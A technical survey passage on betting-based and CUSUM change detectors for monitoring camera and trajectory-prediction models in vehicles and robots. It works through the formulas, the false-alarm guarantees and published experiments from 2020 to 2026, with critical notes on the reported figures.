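A CUSUM with an average run length of a million frames gives a false alarm on the camera about every nine hours. Betting-based detectors can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and they don't need a formula for the distribution of normal scores. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced the approach in 2003. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and at each new frame bets that the distribution of scores has changed. The bets are fair as long as the distribution stays the same, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

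### From ranks to wealth

Suppose the monitor stores the scores of 99 frames from a clean lens and a new frame arrives. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The conformal p-value turns its place into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s\} + u\,\#\{i : s_i = s\}}{n+1}.$$

Here $s$ is the new score, $n$ is the number of reference scores, the counts include the new score itself, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With 99 reference scores, a new score above all of them gets a p-value below 0.01, and one in the middle gets a p-value near 0.5. Without a change, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any distribution of scores, provided the frames are exchangeable (every order of the same frames is equally probable).

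Before seeing the p-value, the gambler chooses a payoff function $f$ whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. One example is

$$f(p) = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}, \qquad \int_0^1 \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\,dp = 1.$$

The payoff function $f$ multiplies the gambler's money by 5 if the p-value is 0.01, leaves it unchanged at 0.25, and halves it at 1. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything each time, so the wealth after $t$ frames is the product of the payoffs, $M_t = f(p_1)f(p_2)\cdots f(p_t)$, which is a test martingale. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

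Ville's inequality limits how often such luck occurs when nothing has changed:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose each gambler stops on reaching 100. Fair bets can't raise average wealth above the starting unit, whatever the stopping rule. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100, their wealth alone would put the average above 1. A detector that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this limit for any sequence of payoff functions that average at most 1 and never increase with the p-value, so the function can differ from frame to frame.

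### Wealth lost before a change

When nothing has changed, the average payoff is 1, but a typical gambler still loses nearly all their wealth. With the payoff $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.193 per frame on average. After 1,000 normal frames, typical wealth is around $e^{-193}$, and average wealth stays at 1 only because of extremely rare winners. If the lens then gets dirty and every frame has a p-value of 0.01, the gambler needs 123 such frames to reach a wealth of 100, compared with three from a fresh start. After half an hour of normal driving, the gambler needs about 6,500 such frames, or 3.6 minutes of video.

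Smaller bets only partly help. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* suggests the payoff $(1-\lambda p)/(1-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gambler loses an average of only 0.019 in log wealth per normal frame, but no bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1.33. Raising an alarm takes 17 p-values of 0.01 from a fresh start and 85 after 1,000 normal frames, because the loss still grows in proportion to the length of the normal period.

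### Restarting the bets

Page solved the same problem in Wald's test by restarting it, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, apply the idea to betting. At every frame a new gambler enters the game with one unit of money. If $L_t$ is the payoff at frame $t$, the total wealth of all the gamblers and the wealth of the richest one are

$$M_t^{\text{SR}} = L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}} + 1), \qquad M_t^{\text{CU}} = L_t \max(M_{t-1}^{\text{CU}}, 1),$$

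both starting from 0. These are the Shiryaev-Roberts sum and (on a logarithmic scale) CUSUM, with any fair payoff in place of the likelihood ratio.

As with the original Shiryaev-Roberts sum, the total grows by at most one per frame on average when nothing has changed, so raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ gives an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$ frames. Shin and colleagues call a statistic an e-detector if, without a change, its average value when monitoring stops is at most the average number of frames monitored, whatever the stopping rule. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts version never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM version, so they recommend it when there is too little normal data to find a lower threshold for CUSUM.

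The payoff can use measured values instead of ranks. Shin and colleagues applied their detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin before the change was at most −1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A designer could monitor an object detector's confidence in the same way, since it always lies between 0 and 1.

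A minimum average run length is a weaker guarantee than the one Ville's inequality provides. If 1,000 cameras with permanently clean lenses each have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no more than about ten of them will do so. If each instead has an average run length of one day, all of them will eventually raise false alarms, about 1,000 a day in total.

Restarts can also give the stronger guarantee if all the gamblers share a single unit of money. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give the gambler who starts at frame $s$ the amount

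$$\pi_s = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)}.$$

These amounts add up to 1, so the total wealth is still a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost no money on earlier frames, but gamblers who start later begin with less. For a change at frame 54,000, the starting amount is about one nine-millionth of a unit.

The next table compares the methods on the light smear, which raises the score by one standard deviation. The payoff $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ then increases the logarithm of wealth by about 0.42 per frame. The delays are approximate and assume independent frames and a very large reference set.

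| Detector | Limit on false alarms | Delay, change after 30 minutes | Delay, change after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test martingale, alarm at 100 | 1% chance of ever | 14 minutes | 46 hours |
| Restarts sharing one unit, alarm at 100 | 1% chance of ever | 49 frames | 63 frames |
| Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector | One a day on average | 35 frames | 35 frames |
| CUSUM designed for this shift | One a day on average | 26 frames | 26 frames |

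For this smear, the e-detector's delay is about a third longer than that of a correctly specified CUSUM. The payoff happens to suit a one-sigma shift well, since even the likelihood ratio would gain only 0.5 per frame. For a half-sigma shift, the gain drops to 0.07 per frame and the delay is about 205 frames, compared with 94 for the right CUSUM. After a quarter-sigma shift, wealth still shrinks by about 7% per frame, so an alarm occurs only by chance. A designer can hedge by dividing the money equally among $K$ payoff functions, similar to running several CUSUMs together. This lowers log wealth by at most $\log K$.

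The stronger guarantee adds 14 frames to the e-detector's delay for a change after half an hour and 28 for one after 100 hours. Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector has a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its worst delays must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even when the designer knows the distributions before and after it. On a camera, an extra half second to a second of delay seems acceptable to avoid a daily false alarm.

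### Guessing which image is newer

Ranking requires a score that responds to the change. Luo and colleagues avoid choosing one by having a neural network guess which of two images is newer. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than a coin toss, however the designer trained it. Their monitor repeats four steps:

1. Pair the new image with a random reference image that the network has not seen in training.
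2. Let the network guess which of the two is newer.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong.
4. Add the new image to the recent training data and update the network.

Raising an alarm only when wealth reaches 100 limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%. Reaching 100 from 1 takes at least 13 correct guesses. On average, wealth grows only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a change that gives it a slight advantage may never trigger an alarm.

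Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, where an aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway. In 100 trials with a shifted camera angle, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 21.8 images on average. It raised none in 100 trials with the correct angle. In a separate 300 trials without a change, it gave two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%. That is consistent with the 1% limit, but 300 trials are too few to confirm it, since a monitor with a true rate of 2% would still have about a 6% chance of giving two or fewer false alarms.

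They also trained the network on morning and afternoon images and then deployed it in the evening. This change made the aircraft run off the runway if nobody intervened. The table compares their method with two conformal martingales, which scored each image by its distance to the nearest earlier image.

| Method | Average delay | Missed changes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the newer image | 14.45 images | 0 |
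| Conformal martingale, raw images | 161.18 images | 34 |
| Conformal martingale, pretrained features | 37.44 images | 1 |

The paper's headline figure, detection up to 11 times faster, comes from the comparison with raw images. Compared with pretrained features, the new method is 2.6 times faster, so much of the gain probably comes from a better representation of the images. Its delay is still close to 13, the minimum its payoffs allow. The evening images came first, so the gambler had no losses from a normal period to recover. The method loses an average of 0.12 in log wealth per normal image, so 1,000 normal images beforehand would add more than 300 correct guesses to the delay.

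In a hardware test, a small robot floated across a granite table to a docking target, using a camera to navigate. Luo and colleagues added a white strip to the target after every attempt, to imitate chipped paint. Their monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed to dock at attempt 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

### Changed data in the reference set

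A standard conformal detector ranks each new frame among all earlier ones, including those from the monitoring period. When nothing has changed, this makes the p-values independent, so the bets are fair. But after a change, smeared frames join the reference set and make later smeared frames look more normal. For a one-sigma shift, the average p-value against clean frames alone is 0.24. If the set began with 100 clean frames, the average rises to 0.37 after 100 smeared frames and to 0.47 after 900, close to its normal value of 0.5. A gambler whose wealth has not reached 100 by then may never reach it.

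*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives examples in which a change in class frequencies harmed a classifier. When the change was present from the start of deployment, the detector's wealth did not grow usefully, because all the data came from the same changed distribution. When the change came a little later, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected it, although it reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

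The obvious remedy, comparing every new frame with a fixed reference set, lets any error in that set affect every bet in the same direction. Suppose that 100 reference scores are on average 0.1 standard deviations too low, a typical error for a set of that size. The average share of reference scores below a new normal score is then 0.53 instead of 0.5. A gambler who notices this can build wealth even when the data have not changed, and with the best bet size that wealth would reach 100 in about 1,000 frames, or half a minute.

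Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, therefore charge a fee for every bet. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of reference scores at or below the new score, the payoff is

$$1 + \eta_t(\hat p_t - 0.5) - |\eta_t|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number $\eta_t$, which the gambler learns from earlier frames, sets the direction and size of the bet. The fee $\epsilon$ is large enough to cover the error in all the shares at once, except for a fraction $\delta$ of reference sets. For the remaining sets, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. If both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 5%, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

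The deduction also makes small changes undetectable with few reference frames. With 100 frames and $\delta = 5\%$, it is 0.136. A half-sigma shift raises the average share from 0.5 to 0.638, an increase only slightly larger than the deduction. A quarter-sigma shift raises the average to 0.570, so the monitor needs about 375 reference frames before the bet can make a profit. Shaer and colleagues report faster detection than with the standard method once the reference set is reasonably large, for example above 500.

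Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the fee with an exact calculation. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and a new score falls into one of them. At first all gaps are equally likely. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores fell into gap $j$, and nothing has changed, the probability that the next one does too is

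$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

For example, with 20 reference scores, the first new score has a 1/21 (4.8%) probability of falling in the top gap, above all the reference scores. If three of the first ten new scores fall there, the gap is probably wider than it seemed, and the probability for the next score rises to 4/31 (13%). Setting the odds from these probabilities keeps the bets fair even though the same reference set is used repeatedly.

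Kuang and Xia tested this on small photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage. They monitored the uncertainty of a classifier's output, and every stream was damaged from the first image. The table gives the number of images needed to detect the change in 80% of 150 trials.

| Reference images | Predictive ranks | Standard conformal martingale | Fixed reference set with fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
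| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The correction is most limiting with reference sets this small. With 20 images and $\delta = 5\%$, it is 0.30, while the average share can move by at most 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the method using predictive ranks needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than the method with the correction.

Betting only on whether scores tend to be higher or lower misses symmetric changes. When the standard deviation of simulated scores rose from 1 to 1.5 with the mean unchanged, this kind of bet almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations. A second bet, on how far each rank lies from the middle, detected it almost every time. Splitting the money equally between the two bets lowers log wealth by at most $\log 2$ compared with the better bet alone, which is a small loss for a monitor that has to catch unforeseen faults.

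A small reference set also sets a limit that no amount of monitoring can overcome. Kuang and Xia prove that, if a detector must limit false alarms to $\alpha$ for every possible distribution, its chance of ever detecting a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations in bell-curve scores is at most

$$\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With 100 reference frames, $\alpha = 5\%$ and a quarter-sigma shift, the limit is 80%. An endless stream shows precisely what the new distribution looks like, but gives no further information about the old one.

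Kuang and Xia's false-alarm limit is an average over possible reference sets, so a maker who installs the same unlucky set in every car could get false alarms from far more than 5% of the fleet. The limit of Shaer and colleagues holds for each reference set outside the unlucky fraction $\delta$, which is closer to what such a maker needs.

Neither change to the reference set fully solves the problem of wealth lost before a late change. Kuang and Xia's upper bound on the delay grows with the square root of the number of normal observations. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the method with the fee took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate one-sigma shift and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal observations. Their own detector keeps the fixed reference set and the fee but restarts the betting at every observation. With 1,000 reference images, it took a median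 of 51 images to detect a change to severely damaged photographs after 8,000 clean ones, compared with 245 without the restarts.

The method also has no bet sizes or warm-up period to tune, but its computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length, and its memory use grows with the square. An hour of video at full frame rate would require storing on the order of ten billion numbers. The method suits slow streams better. A hospital with 100 images a day would take almost three years to produce as many images as that hour of video contains.

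### Adapting to harmless changes

All these detectors raise an alarm for any change in the score, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, allow for mild changes in the inputs by giving the reference examples unequal weights when they compute the p-value:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s\}\bigr], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

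The ordinary p-value gives every example the weight $1/(n+1)$. Suppose 20% of the reference frames show night scenes, where the object detector makes larger errors, and the car then starts driving at night half the time. An ordinary martingale on the errors would grow, even if the detector performed as well at night as it always had. Multiplying the weights of night frames by 2.5 and those of day frames by 0.625 makes the reference set match the new mix, and the p-values become uniform again.

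*WATCH* runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts to adjust the weights. The other uses the weighted p-values and raises the alarm. Comparing the two also helps to find the cause. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference data for weighting to help, as they would if the reference set had no night frames. If only the weighted martingale grows, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

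Prinster and colleagues illustrate the three cases with simulations in which a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from age. A mild shift towards younger patients caused no alarm, but a shift to much older patients and a new relation between age and risk each caused one.

The weighted martingale needs correct answers during operation, because its scores measure prediction errors. These are practical to get for sepsis, which doctors eventually confirm or rule out, but much harder to get for a driving camera. The weights are also estimates, and errors in them can make the bets unfair. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory, which had omitted a necessary assumption, and state that the experimental results are unaffected.

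### Learning what to bet on

Ranking methods generally fix the score in advance, so they can miss changes that the designer did not foresee. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler choose a new score $\hat f_t$ before every observation, using everything seen so far. The payoff compares its value on the new image with $\bar f_t$, its average over a stored set of reference images:

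$$r_t = \hat f_t(X_t) - \bar f_t, \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t).$$

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector with a learned payoff. To choose the score $\hat f_t$, the system finds the most likely change point in the past data and trains a classifier to separate the images before and after it. The classifier can use an image's features, or answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes after describing the images. The system does not use the reference images to choose the score, since otherwise the gambler could exploit their random peculiarities.

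They tested the method on photographs of birds. In one set of streams, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. In both, the fastest detector was an average of the feature-based and question-based versions, followed by the question-based version alone. For yellow bills, the system arrived at questions such as "Does the image show a bird with yellow beak?" For white crowns, it sometimes arrived at a question about the opposite trait, dark heads. An engineer can act more easily on an alarm that comes with such a question than on an alarm alone. In a test on clinical notes written by an AI system, an update changed the notes more broadly, and the feature-based version was faster than the question-based one.

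The bet size in these experiments was fixed at $\lambda = 0.5$, which is cautious. With an average run length of 1,000 images, the delay would be about 36 images if the gambler asked the right question about yellow bills from the first changed image, while a CUSUM that used the true rates of 17% and 64% would take about 13. Any time the gambler needed to find that question would add to the 36 images.

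The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker than for an exact e-detector. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its target as the number of reference images grows, and their simulations suggest that 30 are enough. But this run length is averaged over reference sets, and a single set can be unrepresentative. If the true rate of yellow bills is 17%, more than a fifth of 30-image sets contain three or fewer. With only three in the set, a gambler who kept betting on yellow bills would profit even without a change and raise a false alarm within a few hundred images. The simulated run lengths may have been acceptable because the gambler in their system keeps revising the question it bets on. A larger set would be safer for a monitor that uses the same reference images for years.

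### Dependence between frames

Ville's inequality allows dependent frames, but each bet must be fair given everything that came before. Conformal p-values meet this condition if the frames are exchangeable, which neighbouring video frames are not. Suppose ten consecutive frames are practically identical and share one p-value against a large reference set. With the payoff $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, any shared p-value below about 0.0995 raises the gambler's wealth from 1 to at least 100 within those ten frames. The chance of a false alarm in the first third of a second is then about 10%, although the nominal limit is 1% over the monitor's whole life.

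Shin and colleagues' detector for bounded scores requires the expected next score, given all the earlier ones, to stay within the normal range, but it does not assume independence or a constant distribution. Driving video can violate this requirement too, because a few frames of ordinary low confidence make low confidence more likely in the next frame.

Luo and colleagues took one random image from each runway trip of about 30 images, because several odd images from the same trip may provide no more evidence than one. This makes exchangeability plausible, but the monitor gets a new image only once per trip. They recommend this approach mainly for gradual changes across many trips or for large fleets. If the monitor used only one frame per second from the driving camera to reduce dependence between frames, the restarted martingale that needs 49 frames to detect a light smear would take 49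 seconds instead of 1.6.

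## Vehicles and robots, 2020 to 2026

A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each second of detection delay. A false alarm can also cause an accident if it makes the car brake unnecessarily. The experiments since 2020 began in a driving simulator and moved on to recorded traffic and an off-road robot.

### Rain in a simulated braking system

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitored an automatic braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and another uses that distance and the approaching car's speed to control the brakes. The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and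 the approaching car hit the stopped one.

Their main detector repeats four steps for every frame:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a range of plausible codes, draws $N$ codes from that range and reconstructs an image from each. It learned from the same 8,160 images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar weather less accurately.
2. The squared difference between the frame and each reconstruction gives $N$ scores. The p-value of each is the share of scores from 2,040 other normal images that are at least as large.
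3. A betting formula combines the $N$ p-values into one number, $M_t$.
4. A CUSUM adds up $\log M_t$ over time, less an allowance $a$, and raises an alarm above a threshold.

The last two steps are

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - a).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each factor is the payoff $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ used earlier for betting on p-values. The integral averages over all values of $\varepsilon$, so the designer doesn't have to pick one.

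Cai and Koutsoukos treat the $N$ p-values as independent, but they all come from the same frame. If a normal frame is harder to reconstruct than 95% of the reference images, and all ten of its p-values are about 0.05, then $M_t$ is about 2,100. Fair bets would reach that level in at most one normal frame in 2,100, yet about one normal frame in 20 is this unusual. The betting guarantee therefore no longer holds, so the allowance and threshold have to control the false alarms. With an allowance of 6, such a frame adds only 1.7 to the sum. In one normal run, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly raised the sum temporarily without causing an alarm.

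They tested the detector in 200 runs, and in 92 of them the rain gradually rose above 20. With ten reconstructions, an allowance of 6 and a threshold of 156, it detected all 92 cases, on average 18.65 frames (0.93 seconds) after the rain passed 20. It gave no false alarms in the other 108 runs, and other settings gave at most two. If a normal run lasts about seven seconds, as in their example, those 108 runs total only 13 minutes, so zero false alarms is still compatible with a true rate of 14 an hour. They chose the settings by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same runs.

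Another version of the detector uses a network trained to place normal images close to one point in its feature space. The score is a new image's distance from that point, and $M_t$ combines the p-values of the last few frames. Cai and Koutsoukos use only this short window because correlation between frames would otherwise make $M_t$ keep growing even in normal driving. The window limits this growth but doesn't restore the guarantee. With a window of 20 frames, this version detected every case, after 13.29 frames on average, with no false alarms.

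It is also much faster, at about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder takes 37 milliseconds with 10 reconstructions and 75 with 20. The simulated camera delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder could not keep up with 20 reconstructions.

In another experiment, lines painted on the road misled a network that steers directly from camera images. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs with such lines, but only 69 of these runs ended in a crash. The alarms in the other 36 runs were not false in the statistical sense, because the lines were a real change in the images.

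An alarm is easier to act on if it identifies the cause. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder so that some of its internal variables respond mainly to one feature, such as rain or brightness. If rain is making the camera unreliable, a car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar.

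### Forecasting errors as a score

Unlike most perception systems, a trajectory forecaster can be checked without any labelling. It predicts where a nearby car will be over the next few seconds, and the prediction can then be compared with the car's actual movements.

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a CUSUM on trajectory prediction errors. They used two forecasting networks and three public datasets: ApolloScape from Beijing, NGSIM from American highways, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. Their main error measure was the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of one nearby vehicle.

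One bell curve describes these errors poorly, so Guo and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of two bell curves:

$$f(e) = w_1\,\mathcal{N}(e \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + w_2\,\mathcal{N}(e \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2^2), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

They fitted one mixture $f$ to the errors before the change and another, $g$, to those after it. The CUSUM then adds $\log(g(e)/f(e))$ for each new error $e$. To see what happens when a designer knows less, they replaced one or both mixtures with a single bell curve that had the right mean and variance. All versions had the same average run length, and 10,000 trials produced these delays for ApolloScape:

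| Known distributions | Average gain per error after the change | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both mixtures | 1.98 | 3 errors |
| Mixture before, mean and variance after | 0.95 | 5 errors |
| Mean and variance only, before and after | 0.54 | 8 errors |

The theory predicts this order, since the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain. A detector based on a moving average took 15 errors and one based on a chi-square statistic took 50. The exact gains may be unreliable, because the paper lists the gain with full knowledge for the other forecasting network as 0.20 in one place and 1.01 in another, which would change the predicted delay fivefold.

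The robust version requires no data from after the change. It assumes that the change adds at least $\kappa$ to every error and uses

$$\log\frac{f(e-\kappa)}{f(e)}.$$

Guo and colleagues prove that, as false alarms become rare, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay over all shifts of at least $\kappa$. The proof assumes that the distribution moves upwards without changing shape.

As with an ordinary CUSUM, overestimating the shift can make the detector useless. In the paper's example, the actual shift was 2.5, and the detector worked with an assumed shift of $\kappa = 1$ but failed with 5 and 10. For a single bell curve with standard deviation 1, the average gain per error after such a shift would be 2 with $\kappa = 1$, zero with $\kappa = 5$ and −25 with $\kappa = 10$.

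### Artificial changes in traffic

Guo and colleagues produced their changes with an attack method from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022). The method alters a vehicle's past positions by at most one metre, which keeps a car 1.7 metres wide inside a lane 3.7 metres wide, and it keeps speed and acceleration within the normal range. Within these limits, an optimiser searches for the alterations that most increase the forecasting error.

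Small changes on the road therefore produce large changes in the score. For one network on ApolloScape, the average error rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. Guo and colleagues report an average increase of 149%, but the errors they list give increases of 35% to 165%, with an average of 93%. Snow or an unfamiliar junction might raise errors by much less, and detection would then take longer.

The increase also depends on the error measure. Root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, fell slightly after the alteration in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. A CUSUM set to detect rising errors would miss such changes.

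Checking acceleration may detect this attack sooner than checking forecasting errors. Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration changes unusually often along altered paths, and they proposed checking its variance. This check uses positions the car has already observed, so it doesn't have to wait for the forecast period to pass.

### The wait for the correct answer

The average error of a forecast can't be calculated until the period it covers has passed. According to Zhang and colleagues, forecasts cover 6 frames at two per second (3 seconds) for ApolloScape, 25 frames at five per second (5 seconds) for NGSIM, and 12 frames at two per second (6 seconds) for nuScenes.

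Guo and colleagues define delay as the number of errors from the change to the alarm, excluding this wait. The next table adds the wait to the delay for ApolloScape, assuming one error per frame.

| Published delay | Time at two errors per second | With the three-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 1.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 5 errors | 2.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 8 errors | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |

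A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and 63 metres in 4.5 seconds. A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens the detection delay. With a limit of one false alarm per day of driving, the CUSUM formula gives a delay of about 6 errors with full knowledge, or six seconds including the wait.

The wait could be shorter for some real changes. If a nearby driver suddenly starts to behave differently, forecasts made just before that moment also go wrong, and their errors appear sooner. A monitor could also shorten the wait by checking only the first half second of each forecast. But Guo and colleagues found that the altered paths raised the error at the end of the forecast more than the average error, so an early check would probably give weaker evidence.

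### Separate statistics for easy and difficult traffic

Trajectory forecasts are usually accurate on a quiet highway and less so at a crowded junction. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, model forecast errors as a mixture of two bell curves, which they treat as a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode's weight ranged from 6% to 42%, depending on the network and dataset.

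The detector keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. It assigns each new error $e$ to the mode $m$ with the larger value of $\pi_m f_m(e)$, where $\pi_m$ is how common the mode is and $f_m$ is its bell curve. It adds $\log(g(e)/f_m(e))$ to that mode's sum, compares the result with that mode's threshold, and leaves the other sum unchanged. Each threshold adapts to the spread of the last 50 errors in its mode.

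Guo and Su simulated four patterns of switching between modes. They compared the new detector with the single CUSUM from the 2024 paper.

| Switching between modes | Delay, single CUSUM | Delay, separate modes | Average run length, single CUSUM | Average run length, separate modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
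| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Independent at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

All figures are numbers of errors. The separate sums shift the whole trade-off curve towards shorter delays and fewer false alarms, most when a mode persists for a while. Changing the threshold alone could not do this. Even so, at two errors per second, a run length of 2,200 errors means a false alarm about every 18 minutes.

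A weakness of the mechanism is that it infers the mode from the same error it is testing. If a fault on a quiet highway makes the errors as large as those at a busy junction, the detector assigns them to the high-error mode, where they look normal. The adaptive threshold is also odd, because Guo and Su divide the limit from Wald's test by a divergence. In Wald's theory this gives an expected number of observations, not a threshold, so their threshold depends on whether the errors are in metres or feet. The false-alarm rates in the comparison above do not rely on this formula, because Guo and Su calibrated both detectors by simulation.

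A sequel, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare pairs of successive errors with normal pairs. Pairs also show how often the errors switch between low and high, so the method can detect a change in that frequency. In busy urban scenes, the estimated probability of switching at each step is about 0.9, so the low-error and high-error modes there can hardly represent stretches of difficult traffic, which would last longer than one step.

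The sequel reports delays of 17.5 steps for the new method, 26.9 for separate modes and 36.2 for the 2024 detector. The 17.5 figure does not fit the algorithm as written, which raises alarms only at the end of a block of 50 errors, so its worst-case delay must be at least 50. The experiment may have used a sliding window instead. The 2024 detector's delay rises from 3 errors in the original paper to between 12 and 19 in the first follow-up and 36 in the second. The delays are useful for comparing methods within each paper, but none of them is a good prediction of the delay for a car on the road.

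### A hazard alarm for an off-road robot

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, monitored a small four-wheeled robot on rough ground. Their detector looks for approaching danger, such as a steep side slope or dense bushes, not drift in the robot's perception. An alarm means a person would probably consider it unsafe to continue.

The robot's logs contain few accidents because a supervisor took over before they happened. The takeover comes after the onset of the hazard, since people watch a situation develop before they act. Kang and Seo therefore had three annotators mark the first video frame at which continuing would lead into the hazard, and used the median of the three times as the onset. The training data consisted of 163 such events and 329 minutes of normal driving.

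Twice a second, the system extracts features from the camera image with the pretrained network DINOv3, with special attention to the strip of ground that the robot is about to cross. A small added network takes these features, the robot's speed and the curvature of its path. For each of the next eight half-second intervals, it estimates the probability $p_b$ that the onset falls there, given that it has not come earlier. The hazard score is

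$$s_t = 1 - \prod_{b=1}^{8} (1 - p_b).$$

If every $p_b$ is 5%, the score is 34%. The system then subtracts the median of the scores from normal driving, divides by a robust measure of their spread, and feeds the result into a CUSUM with an allowance of 3. Kang and Seo don't treat the score as a likelihood ratio, so CUSUM's classical guarantees don't apply.

The alarm was tested at five new sites with a limit of ten false alarms an hour. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came between the annotated onset and the takeover, so one that came a second before the onset was a false alarm. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the published rates and driving times.

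| Site | Driver | Events detected | Normal driving | False alarms | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Robot | 4 of 11 | 30 minutes | 4 | 7.9 |
| II | Robot | 40 of 50 | 43 minutes | 7 | 9.8 |
| III | Human, remotely | 16 of 28 | 9 minutes | 2 | 12.9 |
| IV | Human, remotely | 4 of 13 | 49 minutes | 10 | 12.2 |
| V | Human, remotely | 21 of 40 | 74 minutes | 9 | 7.3 |

The alarm detected 85 of 142 events, compared with 26 for the best of nine methods adapted from earlier work. The median delay after onset was 3.7 seconds, and 64 alarms came more than two seconds before the supervisor took over. The advantage was greatest on side slopes, where the path looks passable but the robot may slide or tip over. Much of the advantage came from the choice of labels, since the same network trained on takeovers detected only 34 events.

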